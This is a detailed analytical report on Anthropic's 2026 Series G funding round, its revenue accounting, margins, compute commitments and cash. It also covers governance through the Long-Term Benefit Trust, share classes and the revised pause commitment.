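OpenAI told its investors and staff that the practice inflated Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars. Anthropic replied that it was following accounting rules because it was the "principal" in these sales, meaning that it set the price and was responsible for delivering the service. *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* relays both positions from Reuters. The rules allow either treatment, depending on which company actually supplies the customer.

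Patience illustrates the dispute with a $1 sale through a cloud partner, for which OpenAI would record about 20 cents and Anthropic would record the whole dollar. The example exaggerates the distortion in Anthropic's figures, because the 20 cents is OpenAI's share under its own arrangement with Microsoft, whereas Anthropic kept about 84 cents of each dollar in 2025. Switching to net booking would have removed only about 16 cents per dollar.

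Reuters calculated that Anthropic paid cloud platforms about $351 million in fees in 2025 on $2.16 billion of sales made through them. Subtracting those fees would have lowered Anthropic's total revenue by just under 8%.

The gap grew quickly in 2026. *Anthropic Spends $2.7 Billion On Channel Partners Ahead Of IPO* (Haranas, 2026) reports that fees to channel partners, which include the cloud companies, rose by $2.7 billion in the first half. That was about 17% of revenue for the period, so OpenAI's claim of "billions" was accurate by then.

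It is unclear why the fees rose so much. Cloud marketplaces provided 48% of revenue in the first half of 2026, up only slightly from 47% in 2025. If all the fees had gone to the cloud companies, their share would have risen from 16 cents to about 35 cents per dollar of sales. Some of the money probably went to other partners, and Anthropic may also have agreed to less favourable terms.

Booking revenue net of fees would have raised the Series G multiple from 27 to about 29 if fees in February were at their 2025 level, or to about 33 if they had already reached their level for the first half of 2026. Both multiples are within Rolfes's range for OpenAI.

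Anthropic's dependence on cloud companies is a more lasting problem than the accounting. They had accounted for only 11% of its revenue in 2023 and 32% in 2024. At the end of 2025, customers owed Anthropic $909 million, and Amazon and Google were responsible for collecting 60% of it. The cloud companies can see Anthropic's prices and could promote their own models instead.

The dependence seems to have eased since then. Lichtenberg's figure of 44% for the first nine months of 2026, combined with the 48% for the first half, implies about 40% for the third quarter alone.

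### Margins

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers. It is high at a typical software company because an extra customer costs very little to serve. Anthropic must pay for computing each time someone uses Claude, so a dollar of its revenue is worth less than a dollar of typical software revenue.

Anthropic's gross margin was not public in February or when Rolfes wrote in June. He estimated it by subtracting all compute costs from revenue, which gave 29% for the first quarter and a projected 44% for the second. At a 29% margin, the $380 billion valuation was about 94 times annual gross profit.

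The registration statement later gave actual compute and infrastructure costs, which Sacra lists. The quarterly costs for the first half are derived from its totals and ratios.

| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Cost per $1 of revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First nine months of 2025 | $2.5 billion | $4.4 billion | $1.72 |
| First quarter 2026 | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $0.72 |
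| Second quarter 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $0.48 |
| Third quarter 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $0.58 |

These costs are an imperfect guide to gross margin. They include computing that doesn't serve customers, such as training new models, so the true margin on existing sales should be higher than the table suggests. But they leave out the fees Anthropic pays channel partners on many of its sales. After compute and those fees, Anthropic kept about 28 cents of each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026.

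Rolfes had warned in June that the second quarter might look better than it should, because Anthropic was renting a large amount of computing from SpaceX at a temporary discount. The full price of $1.25 billion a month would apply from July. He wrote that if costs rose again in the third quarter, the improvement had been due to timing. Costs did rise that quarter, but only part of the way back to their earlier level.

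Anthropic blamed its weaker margin on compute bought under short-term commitments, which cost $5.0 billion in the third quarter. It described this compute as significantly more expensive than capacity under long contracts. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that TechCrunch thought the weaker margin was more likely to be temporary than lasting.

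Anthropic's explanation is plausible but requires a large price difference. Compute would have stayed at 48 cents per dollar of revenue if the bill had been about $1.7 billion lower. The price difference accounts for the whole increase only if the short-term capacity would otherwise have cost a third less.

Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which leaves out stock-based pay and certain charitable charges, was 19% in the second quarter and 15% in the third. With those costs included, the margins were 8% and minus 3%. Stock-based pay is a real cost to investors because it dilutes their holdings, so the adjusted margins overstate Anthropic's profitability.

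Anthropic told investors that its gross margin would rise from roughly 50% to 77% by 2028, according to Patience, who cites The Wall Street Journal and The Information. That would be close to the margin of an ordinary software company, but price competition could prevent it.

### A few large customers

Two unnamed customers each provided 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, or about $550 million. *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026) cites an earlier report by The Information that the two largest customers contributed about $1.2 billion when the run rate was around $4 billion. Some investors guessed these were Cursor, an AI programming tool, and GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, but neither Anthropic nor the companies have confirmed this.

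If the guess is right, the risk was greater than it looks from the percentages. Both tools let users choose among several companies' models, and Cursor has since built its own model on an open Chinese one. Claude Code also competes with both tools, so Anthropic's growth gave two of its largest customers a reason to buy elsewhere. Forbes reported that Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product.

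Anthropic depended less on its largest customers as it grew. No customer provided more than 10% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The five largest together provided about 25% over that period and 21% in the third quarter.

Few customers are tied to Anthropic by long contracts. At the end of September, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted services still to deliver, less than one quarter's revenue. A company that decides its AI bill is too high can usually just use less. In June, Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reported growing concern about such bills. It cited a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain, which found that for many "the value didn't arrive".

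Anthropic may also give up some revenue by cutting off customers who break its usage policy or commercial terms. It estimated that such customers provided 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion.

### What could investors know in February?

In February, the public could see that the run rate had risen from about $9 billion to $14 billion in six weeks, and could also have read about the two large customers. Recognised revenue for 2025 became public only when Reuters reported it in late September 2026, but GIC, Coatue and other large investors almost certainly saw accounts for most or all of 2025 before they invested.

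Rolfes's method gives an idea of what those investors had to believe. In June he calculated that a $965 billion valuation required Anthropic to generate $120 billion to $135 billion in annual free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and investment) by 2030. He assumed that investors want a 12% annual return and that Anthropic would eventually turn 30% to 35% of its revenue into free cash flow.

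At a $380 billion valuation, the same assumptions require $47 billion to $53 billion of free cash flow and roughly $135 billion to $177 billion of revenue in 2030. That revenue would be about 10 to 13 times the February run rate and would take growth of around 70% to 80% a year.

Given what investors knew, the revenue target was ambitious but reasonable. For three years, Anthropic had grown far faster than the target required. If sales had kept growing from February at the late-2025 pace of 46% a quarter, without the surge that nobody could have counted on, the run rate would have reached about $36 billion by the end of September. The Series G valuation would then have been about 11 times run-rate revenue.

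The actual results were better. Revenue over the 12 months to September was $35.3 billion, so $380 billion was about 11 times sales for that period. But an investor in February could not have known that quarterly revenue was about to more than double twice in a row. Even in June, with much more evidence, Rolfes estimated that existing customers' spending was growing by 40% a year, and by 70% at most, while Sacra's figures show that it had risen to about nine times its level of a year earlier.

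The margin assumption was riskier. According to its 2025 accounts, Anthropic spent $1.72 on compute for every dollar of revenue, and investors needed it to keep at least 30 cents of each dollar as free cash within a few years. In Rolfes's pessimistic case, where gross margin stays below 35%, Anthropic was worth $180 billion to $290 billion in June, well below the Series G price, even though its run rate had more than tripled since February. In his middle case, with a gross margin of 40% to 50%, it was worth $550 billion to $875 billion.

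## What was the money for, and how much of it was spent?

Anthropic said it would spend the Series G on research, products and infrastructure, but it appears to have spent little of the money. Payments from customers covered its running costs in 2026, and at the end of September it held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, more than four times what the round had raised. The $30 billion was more useful as a reserve, because Anthropic was about to sign very large contracts for compute and suppliers can more easily trust a company with cash to honor a long contract.

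### The stated uses

Anthropic did not say how much would go to each use. Krishna Rao, its chief financial officer, said only that the company would keep building "enterprise-grade products and models" for its customers.

All three uses consist largely of paying for compute, so the split between them matters less than it might seem. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that serving customers cost $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, while computing for research and development cost $9.7 billion. The research and development figure probably includes researchers' pay, since Anthropic's total compute and infrastructure bill for the period was about $9.0 billion. If so, at least $6.6 billion of that bill, or nearly three-quarters, went to research and other internal work.

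### Why the money has to come first

A data centre takes one to two years to build, so an AI company must reserve much of its compute before it knows how many customers will want it. Some contracts are take-or-pay, meaning the buyer owes the money whether or not it uses the capacity.

Suppose a company has $10 billion of annual revenue, expects that to reach $40 billion in two years, and needs 50 cents of compute for each dollar of revenue. It orders $20 billion of compute for that year.

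- If revenue reaches only $15 billion, the company is $5 billion short before it has paid any staff. A cash reserve can fill the gap while sales catch up. Without one, the company could go bankrupt even though its sales had grown by half.
- If demand reaches $60 billion, the company has enough compute for only $40 billion of sales. It must turn customers away or rent more capacity at short notice, usually at a higher price.

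Dario Amodei described the same problem at the DealBook Summit in December 2025, according to Sources' *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning*. He wanted to buy an amount Anthropic could afford "even in the 10th percentile scenario", meaning a forecast that growth should beat nine times out of ten. He said the room for error depended on Anthropic's margins, because a company that keeps more of each dollar can survive a bigger mistake.

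Amodei was blunter in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, released the day after the Series G. They discussed why Anthropic didn't buy more compute if extremely capable AI was close. If revenue kept growing tenfold a year, it would pass $1 trillion in about two years, and Anthropic could in theory order compute on the same scale. But if revenue then came to only $800 billion, Amodei said, "there's no hedge on Earth that could stop me from going bankrupt". According to Fortune (2026), he accepted the risk of being unable to meet all the demand, and accused unnamed rivals of "YOLOing", slang for taking reckless risks.

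Anthropic ran short of compute and had to rent $5.0 billion of expensive short-term capacity in the third quarter of 2026. It went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The shortage was only part of the reason, because the quarter also included $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a donation-matching programme. Without those charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The shortage was expensive but not dangerous, which supports Amodei's view that ordering too little compute is safer than ordering too much.

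### What Anthropic had promised to buy

Anthropic had three large public commitments when the Series G closed: the Azure contract, a plan to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, and an arrangement to use more of Google's TPUs. It later signed much larger contracts.

| Supplier or project | Amount | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft Azure | $30 billion | November 2025 |
| US computing infrastructure | $50 billion | November 2025 |
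| Amazon | more than $100 billion over ten years | April 2026 |
| SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion through 2029 | May to October 2026 |
| Google's cloud | about $121.3 billion | total stated in November 2026 |
| Anthropic Direct | $125.2 billion of rent over five years | from about September 2026 |

The Amazon figure comes from Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) and the Google figure from Rijo, who notes that it had risen by almost $7 billion in a week. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives the amounts for SpaceX and Anthropic Direct. Under Anthropic Direct, Anthropic plans to lease data centres that partners run for it, so that it depends less on cloud companies that also compete with it. Some of the rows may overlap, so adding them together could count the same spending twice.

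Anthropic's total commitments came to $900.9 billion by 10 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). News reports in October gave totals between $518 billion and $750 billion. The totals differ partly because some reports left out leases and partly because Anthropic kept signing contracts.

Forlini also reports, probably from a misreading, that Anthropic signed $417 billion of compute deals on 31 December 2025. Annual accounts often list large contracts signed after the year ended, and Anthropic's big agreements with Amazon and SpaceX date from 2026. If the deals had been signed by then, Series G investors would have bought into a company whose obligations exceeded its valuation.

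When Anthropic's commitments totaled $895.4 billion, about $213.8 billion, or nearly a quarter, was not firm because it was in arrangements with termination rights or unmet conditions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). But the total excluded another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expected to pay under contracts without a fixed price.

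The payments are spread over 19 years. About $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026, slightly more than a year of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic expects $451.6 billion to fall due by the end of 2030. If that total includes the $70.7 billion, payments from October 2027 to the end of 2030 would average about $117 billion a year.

Anthropic would need about $200 billion of annual revenue to support that bill if compute still cost it 58 cents per dollar of revenue, as in the third quarter. Revenue would have to grow about 50% a year to reach that level by the middle of the period, and it grew by nearly that much in the third quarter alone. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) also concludes that annual revenue must rise to hundreds of billions of dollars, and warns that Anthropic could struggle to pay if demand is close to its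 peak. Kahn points out that Anthropic cannot cut much of its compute bill when customers cut their spending.

### How much cash was left

After reading the October registration statement, which contained accounts to 30 June, Mowshowitz wrote that "Anthropic has spent very little money." By his reading, the company had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion, and its cash flow for the first half of 2026 was positive, at $3.9 billion.

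Other reports of the accounts support him. PitchBook also put operating cash flow at plus $3.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *PitchBook says accounting drives Anthropic's $80.7 billion loss* (2026). On 30 September, Anthropic had $95.6 billion in cash, $36.3 billion in short-term investments and $14.8 billion of available credit, according to 东方财富网's *Anthropic现金及短期投资合计1319亿美元 前三季度经营现金流转正* (2026), a Chinese news report. The same report put operating cash flow for the first nine months at $6.6 billion.

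Mowshowitz's figures imply that Anthropic had used about $10 billion of investors' money since it was founded. It had spent far more in total, but customers had paid for most of it.

Anthropic generated cash from its operations in the first half even though it made an operating loss of $693 million. Stock-based pay probably explains much of the difference, since it counts as an expense but uses no cash. Operating cash flow excludes purchases of long-lived equipment, so Anthropic may have spent some of the Series G money on those.

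Nobody can trace the Series G money itself, but Anthropic's total spending on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year was less than a third of the round, and its revenue for the same period was $16.3 billion. The Series H then raised another $65 billion in May, before Anthropic could have used much of the February money.

The money was left over mainly because revenue rose much faster than compute costs, which investors could not have counted on in February. In 2025, Anthropic spent $1.72 on compute for every dollar of revenue. At that ratio, its $14 billion run rate would have required $24 billion of compute a year, $10 billion more than its revenue, before salaries. The Series G would have covered that gap for about three years, or less if the company kept growing.

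### The $80 billion loss

Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the same half-year in which its operations produced cash, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic logged net loss of over US$80 billion in first half* (2026). About $72.4 billion of the loss came from convertible notes, which had become more valuable as Anthropic's valuation rose.

Suppose an investor lends a company $1 billion through a note that can convert into 100 million shares, each worth $10. If the share price rises to $25, the investor can exchange the note for $2.5 billion of stock. A company that carries the note at current value must then show a debt of $2.5 billion and record the $1.5 billion increase as a loss, even though it hasn't paid anyone. If the share price fell again, the company would record a gain.

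Amazon's notes could account for most of the charge. Anthropic's preferred stock rose by about $33 a share between the Series G and the Series H, adjusted for the stock split. Multiplying that increase by the 1.84 billion shares the notes could still convert into at the IPO gives about $61 billion.

We can learn almost nothing from the loss about whether Anthropic could pay its bills, but it does reflect a real cost to other stockholders, because the notes can dilute their stakes at a price far below the current share price.

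Revaluing notes and similar instruments also accounted for $21.9 billion of the $23.3 billion net loss in the third quarter. Anthropic's losses since its founding totalled $156.2 billion by the end of September, according to 东方财富网, and changes in the value of convertible notes made up $135.1 billion of that. The other $21 billion or so is a better measure of what it has cost to build the company.

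### Credit from suppliers and lenders

Anthropic could also keep its cash because suppliers offered it credit. In the largest arrangement, the chip company Broadcom leases chips to Anthropic and agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes in place of rent. The arrangement took effect on 31 March 2026, less than seven weeks after the Series G. Rijo reports that Anthropic can never draw this credit as cash.

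The notes carry 9% interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt each quarter instead of collecting. A $1 billion rent payment left unpaid for five years would grow to about $1.56 billion. Notes issued during what the contract calls a "Breach Period" carry 13% interest. This is expensive credit for a company with more than $130 billion available, so it makes most sense as protection against a future shortage of cash. Forlini also lists $20 billion of potential financing from Google and $15 billion from Amazon, which may be the unpaid parts of the investments they promised in April.

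Outside lenders supplied money too. Epoch AI, a research group, identified nearly $50 billion of debt connected with the American infrastructure plan of November 2025. Roughly $35 billion of it was for Google's TPUs and the rest for data centres. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes the planned chip deal, in which the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone would arrange loans to a separate company that would buy the chips and lease them to Anthropic. The lenders would depend on Anthropic's rent for repayment, and Broadcom would support the safer portions of the debt.

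The timing suggests that the Series G helped persuade these lenders and suppliers. Epoch AI found that much of the debt was arranged in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue surged, so lenders could not have been relying on its sales at the time. An extra $30 billion in the bank would have reassured them that Anthropic could keep paying rent through a bad year.

Broadcom's support suggests that Anthropic's cash was not enough for its suppliers. They also had other reasons to sign. Amazon and Google already owned large stakes in Anthropic, and its run-rate revenue had passed $30 billion by the time they announced their biggest agreements with it in April.

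The reserve was also small compared with the contracts. The Series G would cover about five months of the payments due in the year to September 2027. If Anthropic had no revenue, everything it held on 30 September would last about 18 months. Suppliers that signed contracts for ten years or more were therefore relying mainly on revenue from Anthropic's future customers.

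## Did the investors gain control over Anthropic?

Investors did not gain control of Anthropic through the Series G. They and the other holders of voting preferred stock could together elect one of its seven directors, while the Long-Term Benefit Trust had the right to elect four. A large enough majority of stockholders could change or abolish the trust, but they had never used this power. The November IPO weakened it by giving the seven co-founders a majority of the general vote.

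Investors can also influence a company without voting, because it needs their money. Twelve days after announcing the round, Anthropic dropped a promise to pause dangerous development, but the available evidence suggests it did so because of competition, not because investors demanded it.

### What public benefit status requires

Stockholders of an ordinary Delaware corporation elect the directors and can remove or sue them, so directors have strong reasons to put profit first. Anthropic's directors must also weigh its public purpose and the people it affects, but the charter has no formula for doing this. A director can lawfully vote to delay a profitable model because it looks dangerous, or weigh the same facts and vote to release it.

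Like Anthropic, OpenAI is a public benefit corporation, but its directors must ignore stockholders' interests when deciding on safety and security, according to the Harvard Law School study *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026). Anthropic's directors never have to ignore profit and could always choose to put it first.

The public cannot sue to enforce the purpose in Anthropic's charter, because under Delaware law that purpose gives directors no duty to outsiders. Only stockholders can enforce it, and they have the most to lose from an expensive safety decision.

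Willison (2026) found that Anthropic's 2021 charter stated the company's purpose as AI for "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", and that later versions replaced this wording.

### How the trust works

Public benefit status allows Anthropic's directors to consider the public but does not make them answerable to it, according to *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, which the company published in September 2023. Anthropic decided that this was not enough, so it created the trust to choose directors who would take both profit and the public purpose seriously.

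The trustees elect most of the directors, and the board oversees the executives. According to the registration statement, as reported in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They also cannot veto a merger. Under the charter that Fried and Reiter examined, the trustees were entitled only to five days' notice of certain major transactions.

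The trust's power comes from Class T common stock, which only the trust can hold. Class T has no claim on profits, but it lets the trust elect and remove a set number of directors.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is legally a purpose trust, which exists to pursue a goal instead of serving named beneficiaries. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped draft its rules as Anthropic's outside counsel, describe them in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Anthropic chose the first five trustees. Since then, the sitting trustees have chosen new ones after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. According to Zinner, choosing a trustee takes a majority vote, and trustees can serve any number of one-year terms.

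The trustees can ask Anthropic for information, but Anthropic can refuse some requests, for example to protect confidential customer data. The company can take legal action to enforce the trust's terms, and so can groups of stockholders who have owned enough stock for long enough.

| Trustee | Background | Time on the trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neil "Buddy" Shah (chair) | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | since 2023 |
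| Jason Matheny | Head of RAND, a policy research institute | 2023 to December 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | Founder of the Alignment Research Center, which studies AI safety | 2023 to April 2024 |
| Kanika Bahl | Head of the charity Evidence Action | from 2023, left by January 2026 |
| Zach Robinson | Interim head of the charity Effective Ventures US | from 2023, left by January 2026 |
| Richard Fontaine | Head of the Center for a New American Security | joined by January 2026 |
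| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Former California Supreme Court justice | from January 2026, left by October 2026 |
| Ben Bernanke | Former chairman of the Federal Reserve | since June 2026 |
| Christopher Stubbs | Harvard physicist and government adviser on national security | since October 2026 |

Anthropic (2026) announced Cuéllar's appointment to the trust on 21 January, three weeks before the Series G. The trust then had three trustees, Shah, Fontaine and Cuéllar, and two empty seats. One seat was still empty in October, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

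### How its power over the board grew

Anthropic phased in the trust's power so that it could correct mistakes in an untested design. The trust began with the right to elect one of five directors. According to Fried and Reiter, it would gain a second seat in May 2026 or once the company had raised $5 billion, whichever came first, and a third in May 2027 or at $6 billion.

Anthropic raised the money long before those dates. According to Forge, it had raised more than $5 billion by November 2024 and about $10 billion by March 2025. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, which analyses a 2024 charter, expected the trust to gain its second seat in July 2024 and its third in November 2024. The trust therefore had the right to elect a majority of the board at least 11 months before the Series G.

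In February 2026 the trust's entitlement rose from three of five board seats to four of seven, so its share fell from 60% to 57%.

The charter amendment that authorised the Series G shares probably also enlarged the board. According to Zinner, the trust gained its right to four seats in February, under Anthropic's charter as a private company. Anthropic had to amend that charter to issue the new shares, although neither Zinner nor Forge explicitly links the seats to the round.

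Adding two board seats did not favour the investors. Fried and Reiter report that the board could grow without the trust's consent only if the trust elected at least half of the new directors. The trust got one of the two seats.

### Who joined the board that spring

Anthropic announced on 13 February, the day after the Series G, that Chris Liddell had joined its board. He is a former chief financial officer of Microsoft and was a deputy chief of staff in Donald Trump's first White House. Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, followed on 14 April (Das, 2026, *Anthropic adds Novartis CEO Vas Narasimhan to its board*). Anthropic said that the trust had appointed Narasimhan and that directors chosen by the trust now made up a majority of the board.

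The table shows the board in April 2026, using Fried and Reiter's account of who elected each director.

| Director | Background | Elected by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Daniela Amodei | Co-founder and president of Anthropic | the trust |
| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix | the trust |
| Jay Kreps | Co-founder of the software company Confluent | the trust |
| Vas Narasimhan | Chief executive of Novartis | the trust |
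| Dario Amodei | Co-founder and chief executive of Anthropic | common stock |
| Chris Liddell | Former Microsoft finance chief | common stock |
| Yasmin Razavi | Investor at Spark Capital | voting preferred stock |

The trust's majority depended on Daniela Amodei, who helps run the company and owns a large amount of its stock. Only three of the seven directors were outsiders chosen by the trust. If they had opposed management on a safety question, the two Amodeis, Liddell and Razavi could have outvoted them. The trust could then have replaced Daniela Amodei, since it can apparently remove its directors at any time without giving a reason, but that would have meant open conflict with the founders.

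Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor who has followed the trust, first inferred that it had appointed Liddell, because otherwise its appointees did not seem to make up a majority of the board. He later accepted that Anthropic was more likely counting Daniela Amodei toward that majority.

The trust's majority lasted about five weeks. Kreps left on 22 May, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by stockholders. Anthropic announced its Series H six days later. The trust could still elect a fourth director, but its directors had no majority while that seat was empty.

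### What could Series G investors vote on?

Anthropic created a board seat in 2023 for investors in the Series C and later rounds. Razavi, whose firm led the Series C, held that seat in 2026. Series G investors with voting shares joined the group that elected her but had no seat of their own.

The directors chosen by investors and other stockholders had some power to block decisions. The charter allowed certain decisions, listed in a separate agreement with investors, to require approval from either the director elected by preferred stockholders or at least 61% of the board. On a board of seven, 61% means five votes, so the trust's four directors could not approve these decisions alone. The preferred director could not block them alone, because five of the other six directors could approve them. Fried and Reiter note that the agreement is not public, so it could cover a few technical decisions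 or nearly everything important.

Stockholders of a Delaware company also normally vote on mergers and changes to the charter. Series G shares made up about 8.7% of Anthropic's stock, and the voting portion was about 4% if the G-2 shares carried no votes. Even if the new investors had all voted together, they would have needed support from many other stockholders to win.

### Share classes since the IPO

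Before the listing, Anthropic's leaders had no special voting rights. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the company planned to give them these rights to help protect them from pressure by outside shareholders. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out the resulting voting structure.

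| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | yes | one per share, but together only 49.9% of the general vote |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | yes, the same as Class A | none, except where the law requires one |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | no | 50.1% of the general vote |
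| T | The trust (one share) | no | elects and removes four of the seven directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | no | certain limited matters |

The founders' company holds 50.1% of the general vote, which elects the three directors the trust does not choose. It could therefore elect a candidate even if every Class A holder voted against them. Issuing more stock does not reduce that percentage. In a passage of the filing that Lichtenberg quotes, Anthropic warns that Class A holders generally cannot affect the outcome "regardless of how they vote".

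If no majority of the founders agrees, their share generally votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares. The founders' share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three founders still at the company. Public shareholders would then control the general vote, but the trust would still elect most of the board.

Class N shares are worth as much as Class A shares and earn the same share of any dividends Anthropic pays, but their owners can't vote for directors or on general proposals. Class N shares usually convert to Class A shares when sold to an unaffiliated buyer, so the buyer gets voting rights the seller didn't have.

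With ordinary shares, Amazon and Google's combined 28% stake at the IPO would have made them a powerful voting bloc.

The founders gained the most formal power in the IPO, and ordinary investors lost some. Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company", which can exempt it from some rules on independent directors. Series G investors whose shares became Class A got stock they could eventually sell, but their votes counted for less.

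### Who can overrule the trust?

The best-known criticism of the trust is that stockholders can get rid of it. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic had not shown the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Little evidence was available, because the company had not published the trust's full terms.

Morley and colleagues describe three ways to make major changes to the trust:

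- The trustees and the stockholders agree to the change.
- The trustees and the company's directors agree to it. This was possible only until the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board.
- A supermajority of stockholders approves it without the trustees' consent.

The second method had almost certainly ended before the Series G. The third, which Fried and Reiter call a "kill switch", worries critics most. Anthropic said the required supermajority would grow as the trust gained power, but did not publish the percentage.

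The founders may have been able to block this method even before the IPO. They held about 13% of the company in February 2026, so if every share carried a vote, they could have stopped any change that needed more than 87% of the vote. Any non-voting shares would have made blocking easier by raising the founders' share of the vote.

*Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* reports that the 2024 charter also required 75% of the board to approve any change to the section on the trust's stock. On a board of seven, that would be six votes, so any two directors could have blocked a change. If the 2026 charter kept this rule, stockholders would have found it much harder to take away the trust's seats than the phrase "kill switch" suggests.

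Fried and Reiter think the kill switch is a good idea. They studied three companies in which people not chosen by investors could override them for the sake of a mission. At Ben & Jerry's, independent directors announced in 2021 that they would stop its Israeli licensee from selling its ice cream, against the wishes of the parent company, Unilever. Unilever then gave the licensee permanent rights to sell it. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, partly over safety, but he soon returned, and most of the directors who had removed him left. In both cases the directors' decision hurt investors and had the opposite of its intended effect.

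Fried told Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that the threat of removal would keep Anthropic's trustees from going too far. He acknowledged that the arrangement had not been tested.

The same threat could make the trustees too cautious. Fried and Reiter expect investors to leave the trust alone if humanity is really in danger, partly for fear of public criticism or government action. But a serious dispute would probably be about whether the danger was real. Trustees might want to stop a model that most stockholders considered safe, and neither side could prove its case until much later.

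The IPO changed who could overrule the trust. Mowshowitz concludes from the registration statement that the founders and employees together can now do so. Outside investors cannot win even an ordinary general vote without the founders. The trustees therefore have less reason to fear outside investors than Fried assumed in June, and more reason to fear the founders and employees of the company they are supposed to oversee.

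### Does the trust guard AI safety?

Mowshowitz also writes that the trust looks like a body for good governance, not for AI safety. The list of trustees supports this view. Christiano, a leading researcher on how to make advanced AI do what people want, left the trust in April 2024 for a government post on AI safety. Kingston thought in mid-2026 that the trust covered foreign policy and economic disruption well but was weaker on the danger of people losing control of AI.

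The trustees have some concern about that danger. Kingston notes that Bernanke endorsed a book warning that superhuman AI could destroy humanity. Stubbs, who joined later, has scientific training and has advised the government on security.

The trustees choose directors, and experience of judging executives and running large institutions is useful for that. Anthropic said Fontaine's knowledge of national security would help it handle the effects of powerful AI on global security. The company never planned for the trustees to review models, and it already employs many safety researchers.

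However, those researchers work for the company that the trustees oversee. If management says a model is safe enough to release, trustees who cannot judge the technical evidence must rely on management or find outside advice. Hastings, Kreps and Narasimhan, the directors the trustees have chosen, had run large companies, and Narasimhan had experience of getting medicines through strict safety rules, but none of them was a specialist in AI safety.

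A trust of this kind is well suited to noticing misconduct, poor management or a chief executive who ignores the board. It is less well suited to making sure that leaders test models carefully for catastrophic risks instead of rushing to be first to market, which Anthropic said in 2023 the trust could do.

### Can money bring influence without votes?

OpenAI's crisis in 2023 shows how little formal control can matter. OpenAI's investors had not elected the directors who dismissed Sam Altman and could not remove them. But the board reinstated him after nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft.

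Anthropic depends on investors, who can refuse to join the next round, and on employees, who own stock and may leave if a decision makes it worth much less. Zinner points out that suppliers' financing and rental contracts give them rights that their shares do not, but that this doesn't prove any supplier has used those rights to pressure Anthropic.

Showing that Series G investors used such influence would require evidence that they asked for something and that Anthropic did it because of them. The order of events alone is not enough, since much happened at Anthropic in the months after February.

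### The pause commitments

Anthropic had promised to pause development of a model that could be classified as dangerous. On 24 February 2026, 12 days after Anthropic announced the Series G, The Wall Street Journal reported that the company was weakening that promise and would no longer pause if a competitor had released a comparable or better model. Fried and Reiter, who quote the article, attribute the change to competition.

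Anthropic had promised to stop whether or not its rivals did. Under the new policy, it might no longer have to stop if a rival released a model.

Investors had an interest in the change because they had just paid $30 billion for shares whose value depended on fast growth, and a long pause could have destroyed much of that value. But no investor is reported to have asked for the change. A company also rarely rewrites a major safety policy in 12 days, so the work had probably begun before the round closed.

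Competition also explains the details of the new rule better than investor pressure does. Investors who only wanted to protect revenue would have preferred to end the pauses altogether. Anthropic tied the exception to what rivals had released, which fits the argument that one company's pause does little good if another has already released an equally dangerous model.

Competition and investment are hard to separate because Anthropic needs investors' money to keep up with its rivals. Investors may not have to ask for a weaker safety policy if the company already believes that falling behind would make it harder to raise money. Anthropic had reasoned similarly since at least 2023, when it wrote that its safety research depended on building leading models and that commercial success helped pay for them. The Series G expanded this existing strategy.

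The trust did not prevent the change. When the change was reported, the trust had chosen at most three of the six directors, because Narasimhan had not yet joined. A majority chosen by the trust might also have approved the new policy, since directors can reasonably disagree about whether a pause by one company makes the world safer. Still, Anthropic had said the trust would concern itself with exactly this kind of long-term decision.

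### The Pentagon dispute

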